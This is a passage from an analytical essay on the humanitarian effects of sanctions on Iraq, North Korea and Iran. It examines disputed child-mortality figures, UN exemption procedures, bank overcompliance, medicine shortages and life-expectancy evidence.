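Doubts about the survey grew after the invasion of 2003, when occupation officials found a report of Iraq's 1997 census. In 2005 a working group of the UN's inquiry into Oil-for-Food used the census to question whether mortality had risen sharply at all. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports the group's estimate of no more than 68,000 additional deaths in 1991–96. The census data had serious errors, but three large household surveys, from 2004, 2006 and 2011, also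 supported the group's doubts. The organisers of the 2004 survey recorded so few child deaths that they suspected under-reporting and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still low in the second round. All three surveys show only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991.

Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 results to get the embargo lifted. It had the motive, it controlled the interviewers in the centre and south, and something similar seems to have happened in Baghdad in 1995. They do not know how it was done but suggest either pressure on the interviewers or tampering during data entry. They call the fraud "beyond doubt", which is too strong because the evidence for it is circumstantial and much weaker than their evidence that mortality did not double.

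Blacker, Ali and Jones (2007), in *A response to criticism of our estimates of under-5 mortality in Iraq*, defended their figures against the working group and attributed the gap to different data and assumptions. That was a reasonable reply to an argument based on a faulty census, but it came before the 2011 survey. In 2017 the advocacy group GICJ answered Dyson and Cetorelli directly in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, arguing that Unicef's own staff controlled the method and the analysis and were alert to manipulation. But false answers can deceive even careful staff, and the group does not explain why three later surveys did not show the rise.

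Faulty memory is a better objection. Older women are more likely to leave out children who died long ago, and this probably lowered the 2004 survey's estimates for the 1980s. But Unicef's survey showed very high mortality as late as 1998, only six years before the 2004 interviews. Mothers in three separate surveys would have had to omit more than two-thirds of their children's recent deaths to turn a true rate of about 130 into 40.

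The exact death rate is less certain than the absence of a spike. The northern part of the 1999 survey, which Unicef supervised itself, found 72 deaths per 1,000. If both that figure and a national rate of about 40 are right, the north had a much higher death rate than the rest of Iraq, although Katzman describes it as better off economically. Otherwise, the northern estimate is too high or the later national estimates are too low.

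### What the later surveys leave open

The embargo could have killed many children without causing a spike in child mortality, by stopping an improvement that would otherwise have continued. Joe Emersberger, a critic of the sanctions, made this argument to the economist Michael Spagat, who had called the spike a myth, and published their exchange. Child mortality in Saudi Arabia fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, while Iraq's barely changed. Emersberger estimates that the 1991 war and the sanctions together killed over 100,000 young children by 2002.

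Spagat replied that Iraq had fallen behind earlier. Between 1980 and 1990 its rate fell from 69 to 46, while Saudi Arabia's fell from 89 to 43. He would not estimate the number of deaths because there were so many causes, but he thought it "pretty likely" that the sanctions were among the reasons for Iraq's slow progress.

The argument also holds without the comparison with Saudi Arabia. If Iraq's mortality had continued to fall by a third every decade, as it did in the 1980s, instead of staying at 46 per 1,000 births, there would have been roughly 85,000 fewer deaths in 1991–2002, assuming about 690,000 births a year. The total would be smaller if the actual rate was nearer 40. It also includes the effects of the war, the crushed uprisings and the government's own choices, such as adding infant formula to the ration in 1997 against Unicef's advice. It is therefore a rough upper estimate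 of the deaths the embargo caused by slowing progress, and it is far below half a million.

Child mortality figures also don't capture most of the embargo's effects on adults and living standards. According to Garfield, income per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, and primary school enrolment fell from 98% to 88% of boys and 80% of girls in the centre and south. Some of the social statistics came through Iraqi ministries and deserve the same caution as the mortality data. The collapse in income is harder to doubt, since the country had lost nearly all its legal export earnings. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced imports of food and medicine, but suggest that rationing and the government's growing skill at smuggling kept the consequences from being worse.

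### A contract before the sanctions committee

Suppose that in early 2000 Iraq orders pumps, cables and a computerised controller for a water plant. It negotiates directly with a foreign supplier, within a six-month spending plan. The contract then goes to the UN sanctions committee, which includes every member of the Security Council. The committee decides by consensus, so any one member can place a "hold" on the contract.

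The American representative asks government agencies in Washington whether Iraq could use the controller for military purposes. If the agencies are worried, or if technical details are missing, the United States places a hold. During the hold, the supplier can't draw on the UN account, so it has no reason to ship. The plant may get nothing, not even the pumps, until the United States is satisfied and releases the hold. The bank then pays the supplier through a letter of credit, and inspectors check the goods at one of four border crossings.

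According to Katzman's earlier edition of *Iraq* (2000), contracts worth $2.3 billion were on hold in November 2000. These included $765 million for electricity equipment and $325 million for oil industry spare parts. UN officials also complained of delays to water treatment equipment, trucks, forklifts and communications gear, which Iraq needed to store and deliver food and medicine. Computers were a standard example of a dual-use item. By May 2002, the United States alone was holding up almost $5 billion of goods.

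American officials replied that 90% of contracts were approved and that the holds had little effect. The approval rate may well be accurate, but it does not show that the holds had little effect, because blocking one part can make the approved equipment useless. If the committee approved pumps for a town but blocked their controller, the town would get no more water. The electricity shortage shows what was at stake. In 1999, demand exceeded supply by 1,500 megawatts, about a third of what Iraq could generate.

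The United States had a serious reason for caution. UN weapons inspectors were supposed to check how Iraq used dual-use imports, but they left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In their absence the UN relied partly on about 158 staff who monitored the distribution of civilian goods and had no training in weapons inspection. American officials also suspected Iraq of awarding some contracts to buy political support.

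The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion, listed suspicious purchases in *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*. In 2001, for example, a French firm asked for bids on 20 mobile laboratory trucks, supposedly for Iraq's water and sewage company. Such trucks could test drinking water or serve a chemical weapons programme. The Survey Group could not determine whether these purchases broke the sanctions. They show why a reviewer might hesitate to approve dual-use goods, but they do not show that the goods put on hold were dangerous.

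UN officials blamed Iraq too. They reported three-month delays in moving medicine from the main warehouse to clinics, and Iraq refused visas to UN experts. By November 2002 the UN had approved $38 billion of goods for Baghdad-controlled Iraq, of which $24.4 billion had arrived. The $13.6 billion gap was well over twice the value of the American holds in May. Some of the gap was ordinary delivery time, but it shows that approval was only one obstacle.

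### The Goods Review List

The Council first tried to speed up approvals by exempting whole categories. From March 2000, food, medicine, medical equipment and educational goods no longer needed the committee's full review. Water and sanitation supplies followed in August 2000, and electricity supplies in May 2001. Even so, holds more than doubled between November 2000 and May 2002. The programme's growth does not fully explain the increase, because its total oil revenue rose by only about 45% over roughly the same period. The contracts still under full review may have contained more of the complex equipment that worried reviewers.

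In May 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1409. Previously, a contract could go ahead only if no committee member objected. Under the new rules, in force from July, UN weapons experts checked each contract against a Goods Review List of dual-use items. The committee ruled only on listed items, and everything else could go ahead.

The list in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001), which members could still refine before adoption, covered computers, advanced telecommunications, encryption equipment and machines for making computer chips. It left out ordinary mobile phones without end-to-end encryption and cryptographic equipment designed for banking. Experts had four working days to ask for more information. If they found a listed item, they had to send the committee an assessment of the humanitarian, economic and security consequences of approving or refusing it. The water plant's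 pumps and cables could therefore go ahead while the committee considered the controller.

This change should have raised approvals, but there is little evidence on whether it did. The UN totals in Katzman's report are cumulative from 1996, so they do not separate contracts approved before and after the change. The new system also ran for only about eight months before the war began in March 2003. In December 2002 the Council added 36 items that the United States wanted on the list. That month's revision added ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic that also treats anthrax. Such a list protects civilians only while it stays short. The UN later returned to item-by-item approval for aid to North Korea.

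### The turn to targeted sanctions

The Goods Review List was one half of an American plan for "smart sanctions". The United States proposed to let in more civilian goods in return for tighter border controls against oil smuggling, which had earned the Iraqi government an estimated $4.3 billion in 1997–2001. Iraq's neighbours profited from the smuggling and objected, so the Council left the border controls out.

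By then diplomats and scholars were already redesigning sanctions in general. Drezner attributes this largely to Iraq, where the embargo seemed to have failed, the United States and the UN took the blame for civilian suffering, and smuggling enriched people close to power. In 1998 Switzerland began a series of meetings at Interlaken on financial sanctions. Germany followed with the Bonn–Berlin Process on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden with the Stockholm Process on how the UN carries out sanctions. The redesigned sanctions were meant to freeze the assets and restrict the travel of a government's leading supporters while sparing everyone else. When Drezner wrote, the UN had imposed no new comprehensive sanctions for about 15 years.

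He finds moderate support for the view that targeted sanctions are more humane but less effective. His evidence that they are more humane comes mostly from studies of how long sanctions last and how much governments repress their people. These studies do not count deaths, so they leave open the same question as the cross-country mortality studies. Comprehensive embargoes can shorten suffering in some cases, since two studies found that they ended civil wars sooner. Targeted sanctions have a poor record of effectiveness. Arms embargoes, for example, changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time.

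Drezner also warns against drawing general lessons from Iraq, whose economy shrank by roughly half under the embargo, a loss few other sanctions targets have matched. The mortality figures that helped discredit comprehensive sanctions were probably wrong, but the economic damage was enough reason for reformers to look for something better.

Drezner argues that targeted sanctions became popular anyway because they solve political problems for the governments that impose them. They let a government be seen to act, draw little criticism from humanitarian groups, and reduce trade so little that a government can keep them in place indefinitely. Such long-lasting sanctions could hurt civilians, because even a small yearly harm adds up if no one has much reason to end them.

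## North Korea since 2017: a ban on all machinery and electronics

The sanctions on North Korea were targeted at first but grew into something close to the embargo on Iraq. After the country's first nuclear test in 2006, the UN banned sales of weapons and luxury goods to it and froze the assets of listed people and companies. North Korea's trade with China still grew from $1.7 billion in 2006 to $6.54 billion in 2013, according to *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea*, a 2019 report by Féron, Eriksson Fortier and colleagues for the campaign Korea Peace Now. In 2016 and 2017, after further nuclear and missile tests, the Security Council banned North Korea's most valuable exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles.

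The UN Security Council then restricted North Korea's imports. *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, passed on 22 December 2017, capped sales of refined fuel to the country at 500,000 barrels a year and banned sales of metals, machinery and vehicles. The resolution cites a UN finding that 41% of the population was already undernourished, so widespread hunger in 2018 is not in itself evidence of the ban's effects.

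### What the ban covers

Paragraph 7 of the resolution defines the banned goods by their chapter in the Harmonized System, the set of codes most countries use to classify traded goods. The first two digits of a code give its chapter. The ban covers chapters 72 to 89: metals and metal articles (72–83), machinery and electrical equipment (84 and 85), and vehicles, aircraft and ships (86–89). The paragraph's only exception is for spare parts that keep North Korea's civilian airliners safe.

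The resolution bans goods in customs chapters 84, which includes computers, and 85, which includes chips, though it mentions neither computers nor chips. Unlike Iraq's Goods Review List, the ban applies regardless of computing power, so a pocket calculator needs an exemption just as a supercomputer does. The text calls the goods in these chapters "industrial machinery", but the UN Panel of Experts (2019), which monitored the sanctions for the Council, counted printers and flash drives among the banned items.

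The Panel published a list of banned goods that aid organisations said they needed, including shovels, water pumps, pipes, wheelchairs, ambulances, sterilisers, solar panels, screws and nails. Many medical devices belong to chapter 90, which is outside the banned range, but contain metal or electronic parts that are banned. In October 2018 the sanctions committee gave Unicef an exemption for X-ray machines, which implied that Unicef needed an exemption to supply them. Aid groups also reported needing exemptions for syringes and catheters.

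The Panel also described 22 aid projects that the sanctions had delayed or blocked. They involved goods such as drilling parts, refrigerators, greenhouses and veterinary kits, and none was listed as waiting for computers or chips. The Panel did not choose these cases at random, and some of the medical equipment surely contained chips, but the cases suggest that the ban affected patients and farmers mainly by holding up simple goods.

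### One shipment through the exemption process

Under paragraph 25, the sanctions committee for North Korea can exempt activities case by case, but every member must agree, as on the Iraq committee. In 2018 an aid group wanted to send a pasteuriser, a cream separator, a storage tank, churns and laboratory equipment to supplement children's diets with milk. On 20 April the group asked a UN member state to forward its request. The government did so on 12 June, and the committee approved the request on 24 July. The equipment arrived at the end of November, six months late by the Panel's account, and too late for milk processing to start that year.

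The committee took 42 days and the government took 53. Most of the total time, about 130 days, passed after approval. Some of that wait would have happened without sanctions, since aid agencies told the Panel that buying goods abroad normally takes six to eight months.

The UN 1718 Sanctions Committee's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018) sets out what an application should contain. The committee issued it two weeks after approving the milk equipment. Applicants describe the project and the recipients, and attach an itemised list of goods with quantities, values and, where possible, makes and models. They also give the shipping dates, ports and route, list every party and payment, and explain how they will prevent diversion to other uses. If the committee approves the application, it publishes its approval letter and the list of goods so that banks, suppliers and customs officers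 can check them.

Suppliers have to be willing to quote a price before anyone knows whether the sale will be legal. In May 2018, one UN agency arranged to buy 20 refrigerators for its health programme at $2,400 each, but it could not place the order until the committee approved it on 19 October. By then the price had risen to $2,994 each, and the agency could afford only 16.

Approval does not oblige a bank to handle the payment. UN agencies had been sending money from New York through Commerzbank in Germany to a Russian bank, which delivered cash to Pyongyang. Commerzbank withdrew in September 2017, and by early 2019 the agencies had found no replacement, so staff carried large amounts of cash into the country. This breakdown came three months before Resolution 2397 banned machinery, so the ban did not cause it. The Panel found it difficult to separate the effect of UN financial sanctions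 from that of national ones. The damage was limited because agencies spent only about 10% of their programme money inside North Korea.

The goods then have to clear customs in the countries they pass through. In one case, customs officers seized an American aid group's hygiene kits for North Korean clinics and held them for six weeks because the kits contained nail clippers.

North Korea's own hospitals and farms may not be able to use this process. Féron and colleagues point out that the guidelines refer to international and non-governmental organisations, so a cooperative farm that wants to buy irrigation pumps from China appears to have no way to apply. Paragraph 25 allows exemptions for "any other purpose" consistent with the resolutions, but it gives the farm no procedure to follow.

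### Faster approvals

Approval took an average of 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in 2019, according to *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019), an essay on 38 North, a website about North Korea. The committee approved 38 requests in 2019, up from 15 in 2018, according to NK News. The new guidelines probably helped, but aid groups had complained of American obstruction in 2018, so a change in American policy may explain part of the improvement.

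Even when the committee decided quickly, an aid group could wait months for a government to forward its request. One group asked a government on 20 October 2018 to forward a request for vets' kits. The government took 87 days to do so, and the committee approved the request in 14. Average approval times also leave out requests that never reached a decision. In January 2019, a government still had an application it had received in May 2018 for parts to drill 35 wells, mostly for rural schools, kindergartens and clinics.

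The committee later loosened its rules. Under the June 2023 version of the guidelines, exemptions last nine months instead of the original six, and applicants can spread the goods over three shipments in that time. UN agencies can apply directly, as can groups that have received at least two exemptions in the previous 18 months. In 2019 the Panel had proposed going further, with a "whitelist" of harmless goods that would need no approval, but the 2023 guidelines still require case-by-case approval.

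### The estimate of 3,968 deaths

The 38 North essay also contains the best-known estimate of the human toll, 3,968 preventable deaths in 2018. It compares the number of people UN agencies had planned to help that year with the number they reached. For those not reached, it estimates how many would die with the planned help and how many without it, and counts the difference as preventable deaths. Féron and colleagues later published the full table.

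| Programme | People targeted | People not reached | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe acute malnutrition | 60,000 | 5,000 | 1,650 |
| Vitamin A | 1,600,000 | 83,565 | 343 |
| Water and sanitation | 356,891 | 91,891 | 703 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 341,500 | 337,750 | 1,272 |

The last row shows how the calculation works. It uses a figure from medical studies, that the kits reduce deaths among mothers by 32.2%. The result implies that about 224 of the 337,750 women would have died without kits, and 32.2% of 224 is 72. A similar calculation for newborns, with a reduction of 35.5%, gives 1,200 deaths.

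This assumes the kits would have helped North Korean women as much as they helped the women in those studies. But Féron and colleagues describe the country's antenatal and delivery care as excellent, so many women without a kit probably had other help, and the kits might have saved fewer lives.

The water figure looks far too high. The essay did not estimate deaths from bad water among people over five, so all 703 deaths should be among children under five. In the Panel's figures for similar projects, about 7% of the people served are under five, which would be roughly 6,400 of the 91,891. For 703 deaths, one in nine of these children would have had to die within a year for lack of the project. More than a third of North Koreans drank contaminated water at the time, and if it had been that deadly, child deaths across the country would have been catastrophic. The essay's text says that 265,000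 people were not reached, but this seems to be the number who were reached, since subtracting it from 356,891 gives the 91,891 in the table.

In this estimate, delays in granting exemptions account for 535 of the deaths and funding shortfalls for the other 87%. This split was calculated from an assumption, not observed. Every programme was assumed to run at half capacity during an average wait of 99 days, and so to have lost about 14% of its year to delays (99/365 × ½). If programmes had run at three-quarters capacity while they waited, the deaths from delay would be about half as many.

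It is also unclear how much sanctions contributed to the funding shortfalls. Donors gave 24% of the $111 million that the UN requested for 2018. The essay blames donors' politics and American diplomatic pressure, while Féron and colleagues also mention donor fatigue and competing crises elsewhere. Donors who disliked the North Korean government might have refused to give even if there had been no sanctions.

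According to the essay, the true toll is probably much higher, because its estimate leaves out private aid groups and some UN programmes. The essay presents its number as a way to "reframe the thinking about sanctions", not a definitive count. Féron and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the essay, are less careful and describe the deaths as estimated "with reasonable certainty". The number is better read as a rough illustration of how many deaths unfinished aid programmes might cause.

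Neither publication estimates deaths from the effect on North Korea's own economy, which could be most of the harm. In a 2019 report cited by Féron and colleagues, UN food agencies said that restrictions on fuel, machinery and spare parts were forcing farmers back to manual labour and increasing crop losses. Food production in 2018 was 16% lower than in 2016. But droughts and floods also damage harvests, and much of the fuel shortage predates the ban. Oil consumption had already fallen from 3.8 million tonnes in 1991 to 0.75 million in 2017.

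### Why Resolution 2664 does not free banned goods

Resolution 2664, the standing humanitarian exemption that the Council adopted in December 2022, applies only to asset freezes, which forbid anyone to provide money, goods or services to a listed person or company. The resolution lets UN agencies, the Red Cross and aid groups that take part in UN relief plans provide these without the committee's approval when they are needed to deliver aid or meet basic human needs.

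Since Resolution 2664, an aid group that sends a water pump to North Korea no longer needs permission to pay a company on the UN sanctions list for storing it. The group still needs an exemption for the pump itself, because the ban on chapter 84 goods applies whoever receives them. The UN 1718 Sanctions Committee's 2023 guidelines confirm that anything prohibited by a measure other than the asset freeze requires case-by-case approval.

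Resolution 2664 also leaves in place a separate UN rule that forbids foreign banks from holding accounts with North Korean banks unless the committee approves. It cannot make a reluctant bank take part either. In its 2023 guidelines, the committee still described a stable banking channel as an urgent need.

### After the border closed

In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19. Even if the committee approved a shipment within days, the goods could not help anyone unless the government let them in. The effects of the exemption process are therefore clearest in the two years before the closure. Later shortages could have come from the sanctions, the closure or both, and any estimate of what would have happened without sanctions would still have to assume a closed border.

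Trade figures suggest that the closure mattered a great deal. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites media reports that trade with China returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, while the UN bans were still in force. However, sanctions had already reduced that trade before the pandemic, and China may have enforced them less strictly since.

Outside observers have also lost much of their access. Staff of the UN's shipping agency visited in November 2025, the first international UN staff to do so since July 2024. The Panel of Experts ended in 2024 after a Russian veto, and 11 countries set up their own monitoring team. That team's stated purpose is to report sanctions violations, which does not include tracking delays to aid.

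The faster approvals of 2019 did not last either. Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN Security Council to grant sanctions exemption for humanitarian aid* (2026) cites a diplomatic source as saying that 17 aid projects had been waiting since the first half of 2025, largely because of American opposition. The committee cleared them on 5 February 2026, after at least seven months. Because every member has to agree, one government can cancel out the gains from simpler forms and longer-lasting exemptions. The projects covered health care, water, sanitation and nutrition. North Korea had been refusing international aid programmes, so it was unclear whether it would accept them.

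Ignis Community, an American aid group, has faced obstacles throughout this period. In February 2017 its bank asked it to close its accounts, and after Resolution 2397 it needed an exemption to equip a centre in Pyongyang for children with cerebral palsy and autism. On 18 September 2026 it received permission to send medical equipment for children with developmental disabilities. This was the first exemption the committee had confirmed in four months, according to *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026).

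## Iran: exempt medicines, cautious banks and blocked online services

American sanctions allowed the sale of most medicines to Iran, but importers often could not find a company willing to sell or a bank willing to handle the payment. In North Korea, by contrast, aid groups need UN permission for goods as simple as a water pump.

The United States had banned most trade with Iran since 1995. In 2012 it began to penalise foreign banks for significant dealings with Iran's central bank, and by then the European Union had imposed sanctions nearly as extensive as the American ones. Both lifted many of these measures under a nuclear agreement reached in July 2015. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and by 5 November had restored all the sanctions it had lifted. Iran's banks therefore came under pressure twice, from 2012 and again from 2018.

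Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019) reports that the head of Iran's drug regulator said the country produced 97% of the medicines it used. But a third of the medicines made in Iran depended on imported materials. The imported 3% accounted for about 30% of the market's value and were mostly drugs for cancers and rare diseases, which often had no local substitute. Iran also imported 70% of its medical equipment.

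### One purchase, step by step

In 2019, Iranian companies importing medicines asked the central bank for foreign currency. They paid a subsidised rate of 42,000 rials per dollar if the medicine was on the government's list of essential goods. The market rate in August 2019 was about 116,000, and registered brokers offered a rate in between. Many medical products did not qualify for the subsidy, including about 1,600 of the 2,000 dental products that Iran imported. Iranian media also reported that well-connected companies had misused subsidised dollars, so the government's management may have made the currency shortage worse.

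The sale then has to be legal under American rules. A general licence, a standing permission that requires no application, covers most medicines and the payments for them. It excludes some vaccines, biological products and devices, such as equipped ambulances and washing machines for sterilising hospital linen, because of possible dual use. To export these, American companies need a specific licence from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions. From October 2014 to September 2016, OFAC granted licences for 556 of 1,595 applications, including 28 of 108 for medicine and 499 of 1,246 for medical equipment. Some of the other applicants may have withdrawn or not needed a licence. The hospital's cancer drug needs no specific licence, and a European company can sell it without risking American penalties if no sanctioned bank or person is involved.

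The manufacturer may still refuse to sell. On 18 May 2018, ten days after the United States announced its withdrawal from the nuclear agreement, Roquette, a French company that makes starch for medical uses, wrote to its Iranian customers that it would stop all sales to them. It feared for its American business, although the sanctions had not yet returned. Iran's foreign minister, who had an obvious interest in blaming the sanctions, published this letter and three like it. But Human Rights Watch also found evidence that a European company had refused to sell Iran special bandages for epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear.

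If the manufacturer agrees to sell, the importer has to find a way to pay. The United States sanctioned at least 37 Iranian banks in November 2018, leaving smaller banks that were less able to make foreign payments. The importer also needs a foreign bank to accept the money, and at least six banks in Germany, Japan, Taiwan and Austria announced in 2018 that they would end their Iranian business. A British sanctions lawyer told Human Rights Watch that she had to litigate even over exempt payments, and that banks often let a transaction through once she threatened to sue. This is good evidence of overcompliance, because a bank with a sound legal reason to refuse would be less likely to give way.

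One of the two main ways importers got around these refusals was to use banks in countries that the United States allowed to buy Iranian oil, such as South Korea, India and Turkey. These banks held Iran's oil revenue in restricted accounts and paid for essential goods from them. Most of the American waivers ended in May 2019, and the accounts had not always worked even before then. One bank refused to finance ingredients from a third country, arguing in an email that raw materials for medicine "are not a medicine". Human Rights Watch says this contradicted OFAC's guidance. However, *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health* describes raw materials as not exempt during the earlier wave of sanctions, so people outside this bank may also have found the rules confusing.

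The other way was hawala, a network of brokers who settle payments through people they trust without sending money across borders. It is slower and more expensive than a bank transfer, and Iran's own quality and currency rules make it hard to use for medicines.

*Addressing the impact of economic sanctions on Iranian drug shortages* (Setayesh and Mackey, 2016) lists insurance and shipping among the obstacles to legal drug sales. *Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market* (Cheraghali, 2013) reports that payment and insurance problems forced Iranian companies to pay cash in advance. An importer who pays in advance has money tied up for the whole journey and may lose it if the shipment never arrives.

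If a supplier or bank refuses to handle a drug sale, the importer has to find another one or settle for a substitute. When a European company cancelled a contract for medical lactose, which is used to make tablets, Iranian drug makers bought lower-quality lactose elsewhere.

Banks that refused payments through Iran's central bank in late 2019 were probably reading the rules correctly rather than being too cautious, and the fault lay in the humanitarian exemption. In September of that year the United States imposed further sanctions on the central bank under its counterterrorism powers, and OFAC's position was that even humanitarian deals could be punished if they involved anyone listed for terrorism. South Korean banks cut their ties with Iran within weeks, according to Iran's association of drug importers.

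Human Rights Watch's evidence shows how sales failed but not how many failed. The organization relied on 27 interviews, and Iran did not respond to its request to visit the country. The organization also wrote to 27 medical companies, but none provided information.

### What happened in the pharmacies

The best-measured shortages date from the first wave. *The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran* (Ghiasi, Rashidian and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 40 Tehran pharmacies in July 2012 and again in March 2013 to see which asthma medicines they had in stock.

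| Medicine | Pharmacies with stock, July 2012 | March 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Any inhaled corticosteroid | 80% | 32.5% |
| Imported inhaled corticosteroid | 62.5% | 20% |
| Locally made salbutamol inhaler | 55% | 30% |
| Locally made cromolyn spray | 42.5% | 35% |
| Both basic types of inhaler | 60% | 27.5% |

The last row counts pharmacies with at least one inhaler to prevent asthma attacks and at least one to relieve them, the two types a patient normally needs. The number fell from 24 to 11. Locally made products also ran short, probably because their makers depended on imported ingredients and packaging.

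The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of anything else that changed in those eight months. It also covers only one city and one disease. News reports described the shortages easing later in 2013, so March may have been close to the worst point. But by July 2012 the banking sanctions had begun and some imported medicines were already scarce, so the survey may miss part of the decline.

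Kheirandish, Varahrami and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of economic sanctions on access to noncommunicable diseases medicines*, used a stronger method. They used national data on drugs for diabetes, asthma, cancer and multiple sclerosis to test whether trends changed when the banking sanctions began. Access got worse, particularly for drugs that were imported or made from imported ingredients. Blocked payments could explain this pattern, but a falling currency would also affect imports most.

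Most of the evidence on the second wave is about prices. The rial lost much of its value in 2018, and inflation over the following year was around 30%. The owner of a private hospital in Tehran told Human Rights Watch that new models of imported equipment were out of reach. Patients reported serious side effects from substitute medicines, but Human Rights Watch could not verify these reports.

Mohamadi, Kraemer and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of economic sanctions on population health and health system*, followed 28 economic and health indicators from 2000 to 2020 and interviewed 31 patients and eight experts. They estimate that households' out-of-pocket spending on care was 15% higher during sanctions than before, and that food's share of their spending was 6% higher. Patients described medicines they could not find or afford, and some put off treating chronic diseases to pay for other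 things.

### No clear break in life expectancy

The same study found little effect on deaths. Death rates during sanctions were 5% higher for chronic lung disease, 2% higher for the inherited blood disorder thalassaemia and 1% higher for high blood pressure. Most other causes of death showed no clear effect, and Mohamadi and colleagues found no "compelling evidence" linking sanctions to the trend in population health.

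Their method may have missed some of the harm. One part of the analysis tested whether each indicator's trend changed in 2009, a year they chose because it was close to the middle of the period. They also tried nearby years such as 2008 and 2010, but the main shocks came in 2012 and 2018. A test centred on 2009 can pick up an unrelated change or average out the effect of those shocks. The small increases in death rates are also uncertain because, among 28 indicators, one or two would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance.

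Outside the pandemic, national life expectancy shows no sharp fall either. Sepanlou, Rezaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran*, estimate that it rose by 12.4 years between 1990 and 2023. It fell from 78.0 years in 2019 to 74.3 in 2020 because of Covid-19, then recovered to 78.8 by 2023. The researchers say that sanctions may have made the pandemic worse, but did not measure this. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, examined their figures and found no clear break that matches the major changes in sanctions. He concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that sanctions caused a large, immediate fall.

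*Health system performance in Iran* (2022), an earlier study from the same global project, however, reports that sanctions were significantly associated with worse health. That is a correlation, and other things in Iran also got worse when sanctions tightened.

One explanation for the absence of additional deaths is that Iran's health system absorbed much of the shock. *Health system to response to economic sanctions* (Sajadi and Majdzadeh, 2022) describes decades of investment in local clinics, family doctors and medical training. Between 1980 and 2020, deaths among children under five fell from 108 to 13 per 1,000 births. Iran also extended health insurance in 2014 and makes most of its own generic drugs. If the government and households paid more to keep treatment going, the harm would appear in their finances before it appeared in deaths, which fits the 15% rise in out-of-pocket costs.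 But this explanation is hard to disprove, because the same could be said of any country under sanctions without additional deaths.

Another possibility is that people did die, but too few or too widely scattered to show up in a national average. Suppose Iran has 400,000 deaths a year and medicine shortages add 2,000, spread across all ages. Death rates would rise by 0.5% and life expectancy would fall by about three weeks. The uncertainty range around the 2023 life expectancy estimate is more than eight months wide, so a change that small would not be visible.

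Or the effect on deaths may have been small. Some shortages were temporary, and many patients could switch to another drug, even if it worked less well or cost more. The available data cannot distinguish a small effect from harm too scattered to detect.

Iran's life expectancy record is also better evidence against a very large effect of sanctions than against a moderate one, so it conflicts less with the cross-country studies than it might seem to. If unilateral sanctions caused 3.6% of Iran's deaths, the average that Rodríguez and colleagues estimate for sanctioned countries, life expectancy would be roughly 0.4 years lower. Iran normally gained about that much each year, so a loss spread over several years would look like a slight slowdown. A loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years, as Gutmann and colleagues estimate for UN sanctions, would cancel more than three years of gains and should be easier to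 see. Between 2019 and 2023 life expectancy rose by only 0.2 years annually, about half the long-run rate, but the pandemic alone could explain that.

### SHAMS and earlier warning signs

Majdzadeh argues that waiting for life expectancy to fall means monitoring starts too late. He would track earlier signs of harm, including delayed purchases, refusals by banks, empty pharmacy shelves, rising medical prices and interrupted treatment. In the Tehran hospital case, a refused payment could be recorded the same week. The drug might run out two months later, and any deaths would come later still and be recorded as cancer deaths.

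The World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean office developed the Sanctions' Health Assessment and Monitoring Support tool (SHAMS) in 2025. Before SHAMS, WHO had no official mandate to routinely monitor the effects of sanctions on health. As Mataria explains in *The impact of sanctions on health and health systems*, a country using the tool first records which sanctions apply, who imposed them, what they exempt and where overcompliance occurs. It then tracks health outcomes, seven parts of the health system, and wider conditions such as food security and schooling.

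The tool recommends checking medicines, services and health finance monthly, and staffing, governance and information systems every three or six months. Its quantitative indicators are annual. Each country summarises the results in a two-page profile.

SHAMS should detect problems sooner than death statistics do, but detecting a shortage does not establish its cause. A foreign bank, a corrupt importer or a bad budget could each be responsible, so the tool still needs a counterfactual. The governments under sanctions also own the process, and one of its stated purposes is diplomacy and advocacy. Outsiders should be able to check such data, as Iraq's child mortality surveys show. Majdzadeh also has an interest, since WHO commissioned him to develop a monitoring tool and he co-wrote the 28-indicator study he cites in support of early monitoring.

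### Online services

American sanctions also cover software and online services, with exemptions written mainly to help Iranians communicate. OFAC's *Publication of Iran General License D-1* (2014) allowed companies to provide services, software and hardware for personal communications. Its examples included email, chat, social networking and blogging, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022).

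In September 2022 OFAC replaced it with General License D-2, which added video conferencing, online games, e-learning, automatic translation, web maps and tools for confirming a user's identity. Gibson Dunn thinks many of these were probably legal already, but naming them made their legality clearer. The main change was to cloud computing. OFAC's *Publication of Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations Web General License D-2* (2022) allows cloud services that support communications or any other transaction the sanctions permit. The software must be of a kind whose export the United States barely restricts, such as mass-market encryption.

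Suppose a clinic in Shiraz wants to use a foreign cloud service for video consultations, online training for nurses, and a computer model that reads X-rays. The first two are probably legal because D-2 lists video conferencing and e-learning. The X-ray model is not a form of communication, so the provider would need a specific licence to rent the clinic the computing power, unless the model supports some other permitted transaction. OFAC (2024) encourages licence applications for work that supports internet freedom, but reading X-rays would not obviously qualify.

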